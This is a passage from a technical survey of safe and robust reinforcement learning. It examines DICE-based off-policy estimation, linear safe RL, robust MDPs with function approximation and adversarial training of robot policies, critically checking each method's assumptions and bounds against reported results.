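Safety requires only a feasible baseline and exact budgets. To show that the permitted policies include the best one, Chow and colleagues also assume that the baseline is close to it, which is a very strict assumption. If runs last at most 100 steps, with a cost of at most 1 per step, and the unused budget is 10, the baseline and the best policy may differ by at most 0.05% of the action probability in any state.

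For large problems, the method uses deep Q-learning and approximate policy iteration to estimate the budgets. Small errors then add up over a run. If the true costs break the inequality by 0.1 in every state, the expected cost of a 100-step run can exceed the limit by 10. Training a network to a small average error does not prevent this, because the new policy may spend most of its time in the states where the error is large.

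### Estimating visits from a fixed dataset

All these methods depend on how often a policy visits each state. Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, estimate this from a fixed dataset, without running the policy. DICE stands for distribution correction estimation, and the quantity it estimates is the ratio

w(s,a) = d^π(s,a) / d^D(s,a),

where d^D(s,a) is the pair's share of the data. If the new policy would spend 6% of its time on a pair that makes up 2% of the data, w is 3. Weighting each recorded cost by w and averaging gives the new policy's cost per step. Multiplying the action probabilities along a whole recorded run would achieve the same, but the variance of that estimate can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

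Computing w looks circular, since d^π is unknown. Nachum and colleagues begin with the function x(s,a) that minimises

½ E_D[ x² ] − E_π[ x ],

where the first average is over the data and the second over the new policy's occupancy. For each pair, this is a parabola with its minimum at x = w. They then write x as the difference between a function ν at the current pair and γ times its expected value at the next. In the second average, the values of ν cancel from one step to the next, as in the performance difference lemma, leaving only (1−γ) times its average at the start. Data and starting states are now sufficient.

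One problem remains. The first term squares an expectation over next states, and a single recorded next state gives a biased estimate of that square. A second function, ζ, removes the bias:

min over ν, max over ζ: E_D[ (ν(s,a) − γν(s′,a′)) ζ(s,a) − ½ ζ(s,a)² ] − (1−γ) E[ ν(s₀,a₀) ].

The next action a′ and the first action a₀ come from the new policy. At the saddle-point solution, ζ equals w.

The function ν enforces the flow constraints. If the weights ζ violate one of them, some choice of ν lowers the objective. In a table, ν can take any value at any pair, so it enforces all of the constraints. A function class with fewer parameters enforces only some combinations of them. If ν has to be the same everywhere, the only remaining condition is that the weights average 1, and the solution is ζ = 1 for every pair. If 5% of the recorded steps incur a cost, the estimate for any new policy is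 then also 5%, even if that policy would incur a cost on 40% of its steps.

An exact answer therefore requires a class for ν that is rich enough to enforce the flow constraints, a class for ζ that contains w, and data on every pair the new policy would visit. Nachum and colleagues' error bound has one term for the limits of the function classes, one for imperfect optimisation, and one that shrinks as the data grow. They prove that optimisation converges quickly with linear functions under mild conditions, though the function-class term may be larger. That term can be smaller with neural networks, but Nachum and colleagues say the optimisation term is then difficult to characterise.

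### The ratios in deep networks

DualDICE gave accurate estimates with neural networks on two control tasks, balancing a pole and moving a two-jointed arm. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Marginalized Importance Sampling* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2021) tested DualDICE and a successor, GradientDICE, on larger tasks with simulated robots and Atari games. "Marginalized importance sampling" is the general name for weighting individual steps by w. Both methods were unstable on the robots, DualDICE especially, and on Atari they diverged, with errors that often reached many orders of magnitude.

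The most telling test evaluated the same deterministic policy that had collected the data. This should have made the task easier, but the two methods still did poorly, so a difference between the collecting and evaluated policies cannot explain their failure. Ordinary value learning with a deep network was stable and did best on all the robots when data were scarce. But on most Atari games, no method beat simply assuming that the new policy performs as well as the one that collected the data.

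Fujimoto and colleagues' own method, SR-DICE, first trains a network to predict the discounted sum of future features, then fits the ratios as a linear function of those features. SR-DICE was much more accurate than the other two methods. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that it gives the best least-squares fit to the true ratios if the network's predictions are exact and the data cover the new policy's visits. The fit is exact only if the ratios are linear in the features. They also prove that SR-DICE's estimate of a policy's return is identical to one computed directly from the network's predictions, so using the ratios does not make that estimate more accurate.

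Such errors are more serious when there is a cost limit. Lee and colleagues note that inaccurate reward estimates can still rank actions correctly, whereas a limit depends on the cost's actual value. Their algorithm, COptiDICE, solves the occupancy program from data, with a penalty for moving far from the recorded distribution. This is a single convex minimisation in a table, but it is not convex with networks, and using one recorded next state biases the objective unless the transitions are deterministic.

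A first version of COptiDICE constrained the estimated cost itself and frequently exceeded the limit on simulated robots. The final version constrains a pessimistic estimate, obtained by reweighting the data within a set tolerance to make the cost as high as possible. This reduced violations considerably in Lee and colleagues' experiments. But the calculation assumes that the estimated ratios are correct, so it does not protect against errors in them.

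Later comparisons were less favourable. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) used a cost limit of 5 on eight tasks. The table gives measured costs as multiples of that limit. BEAR-Lag is a Lagrangian method for fixed datasets, and O3SRL is the paper's own algorithm.

| Task | COptiDICE | BEAR-Lag | O3SRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 10.83 | 18.60 | 0.00 |
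| CarRun | 0.00 | 30.17 | 0.02 |
| DroneRun | 15.02 | 14.85 | 0.68 |
| AntRun | 3.26 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| BallCircle | 9.41 | 10.92 | 0.06 |
| CarCircle | 10.82 | 7.39 | 0.11 |
| DroneCircle | 3.68 | 15.40 | 0.23 |
| AntCircle | 17.40 | 19.00 | 0.00 |

COptiDICE and BEAR-Lag each exceeded the cost limit on seven of the eight tasks. O3SRL's average cost over three training runs was within the limit on all eight. On DroneRun, however, that average was 0.68, with a standard deviation of 1.18 across the runs. Because costs can't be negative, one run must have had a cost of about twice the limit and the other two almost none.

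O3SRL avoids estimating costs from the data by choosing among a few fixed penalty weights λ. Its theorem applies to a policy drawn at random from all those produced during training, but the code keeps only the last one to save memory. In the one-state task, the random draw could meet the cost limit exactly on average, while the last policy would have a cost of either 0 or 20.

Recent DICE methods earn higher returns by treating the next state's ν as a constant when they compute gradients, as deep Q-learning does with its targets. In *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025) prove that the weights in their version of this method no longer satisfy the flow constraints. The weights become π(a|s)/π_D(a|s), where π_D is the policy that generated the data. These weights correct for the new policy's choice of actions but leave the state visits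 as they were in the data. CPO makes the same substitution for small updates, but here there is no limit on the size of the change.

Kim and colleagues measured the resulting error in estimated returns on three simulated robots, and added a second optimisation that recovers the state visits.

| Root-mean-square error | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-gradient weights alone | 90.62 | 87.58 | 111.63 |
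| With state visits recovered | 20.70 | 26.44 | 9.20 |
| DualDICE | 58.08 | 162.81 | 20.53 |

In the paper's tests on 38 tasks, the algorithm that uses the recovered state visits kept the average cost below the limit on all of them, while COptiDICE exceeded it on 25. This is good evidence for restoring the flow constraints, but it does not prove safety, since another network estimates the visits, and the average cost was 99% of the limit on two tasks.

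### What linear models preserve

A guarantee against violations does survive for some problems with infinitely many states. Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, assume that a known list of d features φ(s,a) describes each pair, and that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all linear in them:

P(s′|s,a) = Σ_i φ_i(s,a) μ_i(s′),

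with unknown μ. A table is the special case with one feature per pair.

The assumption on the transitions is much stronger than realizability. Under it, the Bellman update of every function is linear in the features, so completeness holds. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example, with feature values of 1 and 2, violates the assumption, which would require the probability of moving to "end" to be twice as high from "end" as from "start". Both probabilities are 1.

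Amani and colleagues limit the cost of every single step to τ, which is stricter than a limit on the expected total. Their algorithm estimates the cost function by least squares and takes an action only if

estimated cost + β × uncertainty ≤ τ.

The uncertainty is small for feature combinations that resemble those already tried, so the agent can judge an action in a state it has never seen. With high probability, it never breaks the limit. Up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the safety constraint, its total reward shortfall over T steps, in episodes of length H, grows in proportion to √(d³H³T), which does not depend on the number of states.

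The agent also needs a known safe action in every state, with a known cost below τ. If it does not know that cost, it must first repeat the action between 16 log(K)/gap² and 64 log(K)/gap² times, where K is the number of episodes and the gap is τ minus the cost. For 100,000 episodes and a gap of 0.1, that is roughly 18,000 to 74,000 repetitions. The requirement applies to each state separately, so the method again depends on visit counts, which function approximation was meant to make unnecessary.

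Amani and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Ding and colleagues for limits on expected total cost. This result also assumes linear structure and requires a finite set of actions. It bounds the total violation during learning by a quantity that grows with d and √T. The average violation therefore shrinks toward zero, but individual policies may still break the limit.

Neither theorem applies to features a network learns during training, because nobody has shown that the transition probabilities are linear in them. Even with suitable features, the implementation can depart from the proof. The theorem prescribes a value for β, but Amani and colleagues tune it in their implementations, and too small a value lets the agent take unsafe actions.

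## Worst-case planning with approximate value functions

A policy that meets its cost limit in a simulator may exceed it on a real robot with weaker motors or a more slippery floor. Robust MDPs account for this mismatch by evaluating a policy under the worst model in an uncertainty set. When values are stored in a table, planning for the worst model is hardly more difficult than ordinary planning. With function approximation, the first convergence proofs allowed almost no uncertainty in the model. Later proofs replace that restriction with assumptions about the function class that are hard to check for a neural network.

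### The robust Bellman equation

Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005) showed how to solve finite robust MDPs exactly. For each state-action pair, the designer specifies a set 𝒫(s,a) of plausible next-state distributions, for example using confidence intervals based on visit counts. A policy's robust value is its worst-case return over these sets.

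The method relies on rectangularity, meaning that the worst case may combine any permitted distribution for one state-action pair with any permitted distribution for another. This can make the worst case too pessimistic. Suppose a task has two steps, and their success probabilities are either 0.9 and 0.5 or 0.5 and 0.9, depending on one unknown property of the machine. In either case, both steps succeed with probability 0.45. A rectangular set also contains 0.5 and 0.5, which lowers the worst-case probability of success to 0.25.

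In return, rectangularity gives a simple equation for the best robust value:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ × min over P in 𝒫(s,a) of E_P[ V(s′) ] ].

Suppose an action earns 1 and leads either to a good state worth 10 or to a bad state worth 0. The estimated probability of the bad state is 0.10, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.15. At γ = 0.95, the ordinary Bellman update gives 1 + 0.95 × 9 = 9.55. The robust update uses the top of the interval and gives 1 + 0.95 × 8.5 = 9.075. If the current value estimates were higher for the bad state than for the good one, the robust update would use the bottom of the interval instead.

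The worst-case update is still a contraction in the maximum norm. If two value tables differ by at most ε in every entry, their expected next values differ by at most ε under every model, and so do their minima over the models. Multiplying by γ then shrinks the difference, as in ordinary planning. Repeated updates therefore converge, and the result is a lower bound on the real return if the set of models contains the true environment. An approximate value is not guaranteed to be a lower bound, because approximation error can make it too high.

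### What linear features allow

*Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning* (Tamar, Xu and Mannor, 2013) combines the robust update with linear function approximation, for problems where the uncertainty set is known but there are too many states for a table. Its method, projected robust value iteration, simulates a long run under one model, P̂, computes the robust update for the states in that run, fits the feature weights to the results by least squares, and repeats.

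The difficulty is that the two steps control different errors. The robust update reduces the largest error, while the least-squares fit only keeps the average error over the sampled states from growing. For ordinary evaluation, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's 1997 theorem solves this by weighting states as often as the process visits them. That is not enough here, because the data come from P̂ and the worst case comes from another model. Tamar and colleagues therefore require a number β below 1 such that, for every model P in the set and every possible transition under the policy,

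γ P(s′|s) ≤ β P̂(s′|s).

The proof has four steps:

1. Take two value estimates. In any state, their robust updates differ by at most γ times the expected difference at the next state, under the worst model for one of them.
2. By the condition, this is at most β times the expected difference under P̂.
3. Averaging over next states drawn from P̂ cannot increase the average error, because the weights are P̂'s own long-run visits. The robust update therefore shrinks the average error by a factor of β.
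4. The least-squares fit uses the same weights and cannot increase the error again.

The estimates then converge to a unique solution. The 2014 version of Tamar, Mannor and Xu's *Scaling Up Robust MDPs using Function Approximation* bounds the solution's error by 1/(1−β) times the smallest error the features allow. Since β cannot be smaller than γ in a task that never ends, this factor is at least 100 at γ = 0.99.

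The condition allows little uncertainty, because no transition may be more than 1/γ times as likely as it is under P̂. That limits the increase in probability to about 11% at γ = 0.9 and about 1% at γ = 0.99. If the simulated robot falls over once in 1,000 steps, the worst case allowed at γ = 0.99 is one fall in 990 steps. A transition that has zero probability under P̂ must also have zero probability in every model.

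In the worked example, raising the bad state's probability from 0.10 to 0.15 makes it 50% likelier, which satisfies the condition only if γ is below two thirds. The planner can raise this limit by simulating the bad transition with probability 0.136 instead of the estimated 0.10. The whole interval then satisfies the condition for any γ below 0.909. No other choice of P̂ gives a higher limit, because the largest permitted probabilities of the two states, 0.15 and 0.95, add up to 1.1, while their probabilities under P̂ must add up to 1.

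### Divergence from a single state

A variant of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example shows what can happen when the condition fails. As before, all rewards are zero, and the program gives "start" the value w and "end" the value 2w. Under P̂, each state leads to either state with probability 0.5, so both get equal weight. The transition probabilities from start are known exactly, but the probability of staying at end can be anything from 0.5 to 1.

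With w = −1, the estimates are −1 for start and −2 for end. End has the lower estimate, so the worst case is to stay there for ever. At γ = 0.95, the robust targets are −1.425 for start and −1.9 for end, and the least-squares fit gives w = −1.045. The estimates grow in magnitude by 4.5% with each update, although the true robust values are zero and the features can represent them. The condition fails only at end.

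Tamar and colleagues show that the iteration may diverge even if the condition fails at only one state and the program stores that state's value exactly. Leaving such states out of the approximation therefore does not guarantee convergence.

The condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. In the two-state variant, the updates converge as long as the probability of staying in state end cannot exceed 0.88, whereas the condition allows at most 0.526. In 2014, Tamar and colleagues ran option-trading experiments, in which the agent decides when to exercise a financial option. They used γ = 0.98 and an uncertainty set that "severely violated" the condition, yet they had no convergence problems, perhaps because the condition is stricter than necessary. They conclude that it is not a serious limitation in practice. However, option trading is a fairly easy test because every run ends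 by a fixed date, which limits how long errors can compound.

In those experiments, the price could move only up or down by a fixed factor, so finding the worst case meant checking the two ends of an interval, as in the worked example. Robust policies were less likely than ordinary policies to produce a very small payoff, but also less likely to produce a large payoff. In a test where the true probabilities depended on the price and the estimated models ignored this, the robust policy did better throughout.

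### Two exceptions

Transitions to terminal states do not have to satisfy the condition, because the value of a terminal state is always zero and needs no approximation. If a crash ends the run and its only penalty is the loss of later rewards, the designer can make it as likely as they want in the worst case. Raising the probability of a crash only lowers the probabilities of the other transitions, which cannot violate the condition.

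Terminal states also simplify data collection in stopping problems such as option trading. If the condition holds for a policy that never stops, it holds for every other policy, so the planner can evaluate every policy on runs in which it never exercises the option. This does not loosen the limit on the uncertainty itself.

The other exception is a class of approximators called averagers, such as non-overlapping grid tiles, kernel smoothing and nearest neighbours, which estimate each state's value as a weighted average of values at other points. An average of several errors cannot exceed the largest of them, so fitting an averager preserves the contraction in the maximum norm. Projected robust value iteration then converges for any uncertainty set and any γ below 1. However, averagers can become very large when the state has many dimensions. With ten tiles per dimension, a grid needs 10,000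 tiles for four dimensions and ten billion for ten.

Worst-case planning can reduce the loss from approximation under state aggregation, which gives all the states in a group the same value. Petrik and Subramanian (2014) show that a robust formulation improves the bound on the lost return by a factor of 1/(1−γ), which is 20 at γ = 0.95.

### Learning from a simulator

Tamar and colleagues' planner requires a known uncertainty set. Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, consider an agent that can only sample from a simulator. The designer specifies how far the real transition probabilities may be from the simulator's, but the agent has no access to the simulator's probabilities, so it cannot exclude deviations that would make one of them negative. The algorithm therefore uses a larger set that includes some impossible distributions.

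Let g be the largest gap between the two sets, measured by summing absolute differences. In a table, the method converges if γ(1+g) is below 1, with a relative error of up to

γg / ( 1 − γ(1+g) ).

At γ = 0.95, a gap of only 0.02 allows an error of 61% of the largest value. If there is no gap, the method finds the exact solution.

For linear features, Roy and colleagues keep Tamar and colleagues' condition and add another,

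β² + γ²g² < 1/2,

where g now also depends inversely on how often the process visits its rarest state. The abstract describes the assumptions behind the linear results as "mild". But β is at least γ in a task that never ends, so the added condition can hold only if γ is below 0.71, which corresponds to a planning horizon of about three steps. When g is zero, the proof doesn't need the added condition, and the original one is enough.

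Roy and colleagues also study neural networks and other smooth functions, for which they minimise the error in the robust Bellman equation by gradient descent and prove convergence to a local minimum. Under their assumptions the method cannot diverge, but the local minimum may be far from the true robust values.

### Replacing the condition

The limit on transition probabilities conflicts with the most common uncertainty sets. One of these is the chi-square set, which contains every distribution P with

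Σ ( P(s′) − P̂(s′) )² / P̂(s′) ≤ ρ,

where ρ is the radius. The interval in the worked example corresponds to ρ = 0.028. For a rare event, even a small radius permits a large relative increase. With ρ = 0.01, the worst case can raise a probability of 0.0001 to 0.0011, making the event eleven times as likely. Tamar and colleagues' condition excludes such sets, although rare dangers are a main reason for worst-case planning.

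Newer proofs avoid the condition by assuming robust completeness, which is completeness for the robust Bellman update, at least approximately. This can fail where ordinary completeness holds. For a chi-square set, as long as no probability would become negative, the worst-case expected value is

mean − √( ρ × variance ),

where both the mean and the variance are those of the next state's value under P̂. In the worked example this gives 9 − 0.5 = 8.5. Amani and colleagues' linear model guarantees that the mean is linear in the features, but it does not guarantee this for the square root of the variance.

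Three methods rely on this assumption, each with a different kind of data. The method in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (2022) learns from a fixed dataset. Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025), in *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning*, use a single continuing run. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, let the agent choose its own actions while learning.

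| Method | Data | What the theorem bounds | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* | Fixed dataset | Loss of the learned policy in worst-case return | Robust completeness; data covering the visits of all policies |
| Mandal and colleagues | One run without resets | Largest error in the robust action values | Small error in fitting every robust update; a run that keeps returning to every pair |
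| Ghosh and colleagues | The agent's own episodes | Total loss in worst-case return during learning | Robust completeness; limited complexity of the possible Bellman errors |

The offline method is a robust version of fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly trains a function on Bellman targets computed from recorded steps. Solving the worst-case problem separately for every state-action pair would be too slow, so the method, as Ghosh and colleagues describe it, trains a second function that outputs the solution for any pair. One optimisation over the dataset then replaces many small ones. This works because the minimum over next-state distributions has an equivalent dual form with only one or two unknowns per pair. The second function's class must be able to represent these numbers accurately.

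The theory applies to general function classes, which can include neural networks, provided that the networks satisfy robust completeness and the data cover the relevant visits. A small training error does not establish either condition.

### A single run and a frozen target

Mandal and colleagues' agent cannot ask for a second sample from the same state, which makes the chi-square worst case hard to estimate. In its dual form, the calculation contains the square root of an expected square, and averaging the roots of single samples gives the wrong answer. If the squared quantity is 0 or 4 with equal probability, its mean is 2 and the correct root is 1.41, but the average of the two roots is 1. Mandal and colleagues use the identity

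√z = min over u > 0 of [ z/(2u) + u/2 ],

which contains z without a root. The algorithm learns u as a further function of the state and action, and can then use each recorded step without bias. To keep the gradients bounded, u must stay above a small positive floor, which adds a small error.

The algorithm also holds its target fixed for a block of steps, fits the robust update to that target, and then replaces it. The proof relies on the contraction of the exact robust update between blocks and treats the fitting error within each block as a separate term. The theorem therefore holds for every γ below 1, with no limit on how much more likely a transition may become, but it assumes a finite state space and linear features.

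Approximation adds an error term E to the guarantee, defined as the largest error at any state-action pair when the features fit a robust update. E contributes up to E/(1−γ) to the error in the values and, because actions are chosen using those values, up to 2E/(1−γ)² to the loss in worst-case return. At γ = 0.99, the latter is 20,000E. With rewards between −1 and 1, returns span 200, so the bound is vacuous if E exceeds 0.01. As Mandal and colleagues note, E can be large even if the features represent the correct robust values exactly.

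The original two-state example shows the same effect of repeated fitting, although its process does not meet the theorem's requirement to keep returning to every state. At γ = 0.95, Mandal and colleagues' algorithm would cap all values at 20. With equal weights, the estimates grow until they settle at 11.4 for start and 20 for end, although the true values are zero. The largest fitting error is 7.6, which gives a correct but useless error bound of 152. Freezing the target and capping the values keep the estimates bounded but do not make them accurate.

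The data requirement is also large. If the function classes are good enough, the number of steps needed grows roughly as 1/ε⁶ for a target error of ε, so halving the error takes 64 times as much data. The bound also gets worse when some feature combinations are rare. In the tabular case, the bound again depends on how often the run visits its rarest state-action pair.

Mandal and colleagues tested the tabular version on a small grid with a cliff, using six million steps at γ = 0.9. In training, 10% of moves went in the wrong direction, and the uncertainty set covered rates up to about 19.5%. The ordinary policy did better near the training rate, but at higher rates the robust policy stayed closer to the best worst-case policy. They also used neural networks to adapt the method to a simulated pendulum with continuous states, but say that this version is outside the theory. The proof relies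 on fixed features and a concave optimisation problem, whereas the neural network's features change during training and its optimisation problem is no longer concave.

### Learning online with general function classes

Ghosh and colleagues' theorem does not require linear features or a dataset collected in advance. In each episode, the algorithm follows the value function that predicts the highest worst-case return among those that fit the data collected so far. If the prediction is too optimistic, the function no longer fits once new data come in, and the algorithm excludes it. The theorem's bound on the total loss grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks.

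How fast it shrinks depends on the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension, d. This is roughly the length of the longest sequence of policies in which each policy's visits can reveal an error that the earlier policies' visits did not. For a table, d is about the number of state-action pairs, and for a suitable linear model it is about the number of features. The general bound does not include the number of states, but d may be very large for a neural network.

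The agent experiences only the training environment, never the worst case. Ghosh and colleagues therefore assume that every state reachable in a worst-case model is also reachable in training. Without this assumption, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially. Chi-square sets satisfy the assumption automatically because they only change the probabilities of transitions that already occur. A robot trained on dry floors thus gets no protection against ice if no training step resembles a slip.

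Two details of the results look wrong. The bound adds the error of the dual function only once for all episodes, although a permanent error in the robust update should contribute in every episode. For sets based on the KL divergence, the number of samples is proportional to σ², where σ is the radius of the set. This number would therefore fall to zero as the set shrinks to a single model, which is impossible because ordinary, non-robust learning also needs data. The lower bound that Ghosh and colleagues list for comparison scales as 1/σ².

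The bound for total variation sets does not have this second problem, but it is very large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it requires

H⁵ × min(H, 1/σ)² × d / ε²

steps, where H is the length of an episode. For cart-pole, with H = 500, σ = 0.5 and a tolerated loss of 50 out of a possible 500, this comes to 50 billion steps even if d is 1. Ghosh and colleagues' cart-pole agent trained for 500 episodes, or at most 250,000 steps.

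That agent also used a different algorithm. It took random actions at a rate that fell from 100% to 5%, and trained two value networks and a dual network on stored steps, instead of searching through all the value functions that fit the data, which would be impractical for a network. The theorem covers neither this exploration nor the approximate training.

The experiments still suggest that training with a robust target helps. When the pole was between a quarter and twice its normal length, the robust agent's return stayed near the maximum of 500, while the best non-robust method scored between about 330 and 480. With moderate random disturbances to the actions, the robust agent's return was 30% to 60% higher than an ordinary deep Q-network's. These figures come from three training runs. Ghosh and colleagues chose one of the robust method's settings separately for each kind of disturbance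 and reported the best results.

### Continuous state spaces

The exact robust update can still contract when the state space is infinite. The argument about two tables also works for two bounded functions on a continuous space, provided that the expectations and worst-case choices are well defined. Proofs usually ensure this by assuming Borel spaces, a broad class that includes ordinary positions and velocities, and by placing conditions on how the uncertainty set varies between states. Some sample bounds for continuous robust problems grow as 1/ε², much more slowly than Mandal and colleagues' 1/ε⁶.

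A computer still has to represent the value function with finitely many numbers. Using an averager preserves the contraction, but with least squares or a neural network, proving convergence requires a further argument about the approximation, even if the exact problem is well behaved.

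## Training against an adversary

In a robot simulator with continuous states, a planner cannot search for the worst model at every state and action, as it can in a table. Deep reinforcement learning usually trains a second network, the adversary, to learn by trial and error how to make the policy network fail. An exact worst case is a lower limit on the return, but a trained adversary only shows that the return can fall at least as far as the adversary pushed it.

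### Two learners in one simulator

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, treat any difference between the simulator and the real robot as an extra force. For example, unexpected friction acts like a push against the foot's movement. Their method, RARL, therefore lets an adversary push the robot during training. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the adversary applies a force to the foot, and on the two-legged Walker2D it pushes both feet. The robot's policy receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r, which makes this a zero-sum game. Training alternates between two phases:

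1. Hold the adversary fixed and improve the robot's policy with TRPO.
2. Hold the robot's policy fixed and improve the adversary with TRPO, using the negated rewards.

The designer sets the maximum force, which replaces the size of the uncertainty set. If the force is too large, the robot can never succeed and learns nothing, but *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that training with too little force produces no meaningful robustness.

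In a finite game, dynamic programming can find an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy. The robot's return at that equilibrium is a true worst-case value. Pinto and colleagues note that exact methods become computationally impractical, and they do not prove that alternating training reaches an equilibrium. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) adds that the equilibrium can be prohibitively hard to find with deep networks, because the problem is neither convex for one player nor concave for the other.

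Training can cycle, as a small game shows. Suppose the robot braces to the left or to the right, the adversary pushes from one side, and the robot earns 1 if it braced on that side and 0 otherwise. If each player adapts fully to the other, the robot braces left, the adversary switches to the right, the robot follows, and the cycle repeats forever. At the end of each robot phase, the measured return is 1, but the policy's worst-case return is 0. Bracing at random would guarantee an average of 0.5, but this procedure never finds that policy. TRPO's smaller steps may dampen the cycle, but the algorithm has no guarantee against it.

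Even without cycling, the reported robust return is only an upper bound on the robot's worst-case return, and a safety guarantee needs a lower bound. For a fixed robot policy μ, the worst case is the minimum of R(μ,ν) over all permitted adversaries ν, so the return against any one adversary is at least that high. For example, a robot that gets a return of 3,000 against a half-trained adversary may get zero against a better one.

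The experiments show that RARL helps. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task, an unusually large number, and RARL's average return was higher than TRPO's on four simulated robots, even without disturbances. The best single policies differed less. RARL's best scored 5,854 on Walker2D against TRPO's 5,418, but 3,590 on Hopper against TRPO's 3,614. RARL's policies also coped better with changes in mass and friction. On Hopper and Walker2D the changed mass was in the torso, where the adversary could not push, which is evidence that the policies generalised usefully beyond the forces used in training.

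### Averaging over simulators

Domain randomisation needs no adversary. *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Hwang and Hong, 2023) describes it as varying the simulator during training in the hope that the real world will fall within the range of variation. The policy maximises its average return over the simulators.

A policy can have a high average return and still fail completely in some simulators. Suppose one policy earns 1,000 in 95% of the simulators and nothing in the rest, while another earns 900 in all of them. Domain randomisation selects the first policy, which averages 950, and worst-case training selects the second. One advantage of the average is that random sampling estimates it without bias, whereas finding the minimum requires a search. Pinto and colleagues reject the average because it assumes a known distribution of models and because they think many of the resulting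 policies would fail in a different environment.

Hwang and Hong keep an explicit uncertainty set. With probability R, the next state is the worst of those reachable in one step from the current state in the training simulator. Earlier sets of this type allowed a jump to any state, even though a gust of wind, for example, can only move a drone somewhere nearby. In the tabular case, they prove that their robust update is a contraction and bound the learning error after finitely many steps. For continuous states, they train a second, "pessimistic" agent to find the worst nearby state, and those theorems no longer apply. If this agent misses the worst state, the estimate is too optimistic, as with RARL.

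### False observations

An adversary can also falsify what the robot observes without disturbing the robot itself. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, call this problem a state-adversarial MDP. The policy receives a false state from a permitted set B(s) around the true state s, but the environment continues from s. For example, a GPS error doesn't change a car's position on the road, but it may cause the car to steer into a wall.

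For a fixed policy in a finite problem, repeated worst-case updates converge to the exact return under the strongest adversary. Finding the best policy is harder, because there may not be one. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states, in which the adversary can make any state look like any other and γ is 0.99:

- The best ordinary policy is worth 100 in every state without an attack, but 0 under attack.
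- Choosing between the two actions at random is worth 50 in every state.
- Always taking the first action is worth 0 in one state and 100 in the other two.

No policy that relies only on the current observation is best in all three states. This difficulty already arises in the tabular setting, so function approximation does not cause it.

Zhang and colleagues therefore limit the damage instead. Using the theory behind Constrained Policy Optimization, they prove that an attack lowers the value of any state by at most

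2 [ 1 + γ/(1−γ)² ] × R_max × D,

where R_max is the largest absolute reward and D is the largest total variation distance between the action probabilities for a true state and a permitted false one. At γ = 0.99 the multiplier is about 20,000. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, returns span 200, so the bound is vacuous once an attack can shift 1% of the action probability in any state.

Their training method penalises this shift. It replaces the maximum over all states with a sum over sampled states, as TRPO did with its KL divergence, so the theorem does not cover the trained network. The PPO version is called SA-PPO. On Walker2d, ordinary PPO scored 4,620 without an attack and 914 under the strongest of five attacks, while SA-PPO scored 4,487 and 2,076. On a simulated humanoid, the score under attack rose from 884 with PPO to 4,690 with SA-PPO.

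### What stronger attacks found

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, turned the attack into a learning problem. When the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP, in which the actions are false observations and the rewards are the agent's with the sign reversed. The optimal policy in this MDP is the strongest attack. It can be computed exactly in the tabular case, but here a neural network has to learn it, so the paper puts "optimal" in quotation marks. The paper also introduced ATLA, which, like RARL, alternates between training the agent and training the adversary. The best version of ATLA also gives the agent a memory of past observations and adds SA-PPO's penalty.

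*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) then made the search easier with an attack called PA-AD. Its director learns which way to push the agent's action probabilities, and its actor computes the permitted false observation that pushes them furthest that way. The director usually has far fewer choices than an adversary that must choose a whole observation, but the actor needs access to the agent's network. The table gives average scores over 50 episodes. Robust Sarsa is the strongest single attack from the 2020 paper, and PA-ATLA trains the agent against PA-AD.

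| Task and agent | No attack | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, SA-PPO | 4,487 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| Walker2d, ATLA | 3,842 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| Ant, SA-PPO | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Ant, ATLA | 5,359 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Ant, PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

Every column allows the same perturbation, so only the search improved. Against ATLA on Walker2d, the theoretically optimal adversary did less damage than the older attack. On the Atari game Pong, an ordinary agent scored 20 out of 21 against the learned adversary but −21, the lowest possible score, against PA-AD. Tests using only the learned adversary would have made this agent look almost perfectly robust.

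PA-AD is also proven optimal when its director is solved exactly, but its director is a trained network too. On another robot, HalfCheetah, the older learned adversary reduced an ordinary PPO agent's reward to −660, while PA-AD reduced it only to −356.

Results differ even for a single attack. SA-PPO scores 2,168 on Walker2d under Robust Sarsa in the 2020 paper and 3,808 in the 2021 paper. The agent seems to be the same, because its score without an attack has the same mean and standard deviation in both. The 2020 figure is also lower than SA-PPO's score under the "optimal" adversary a year later.

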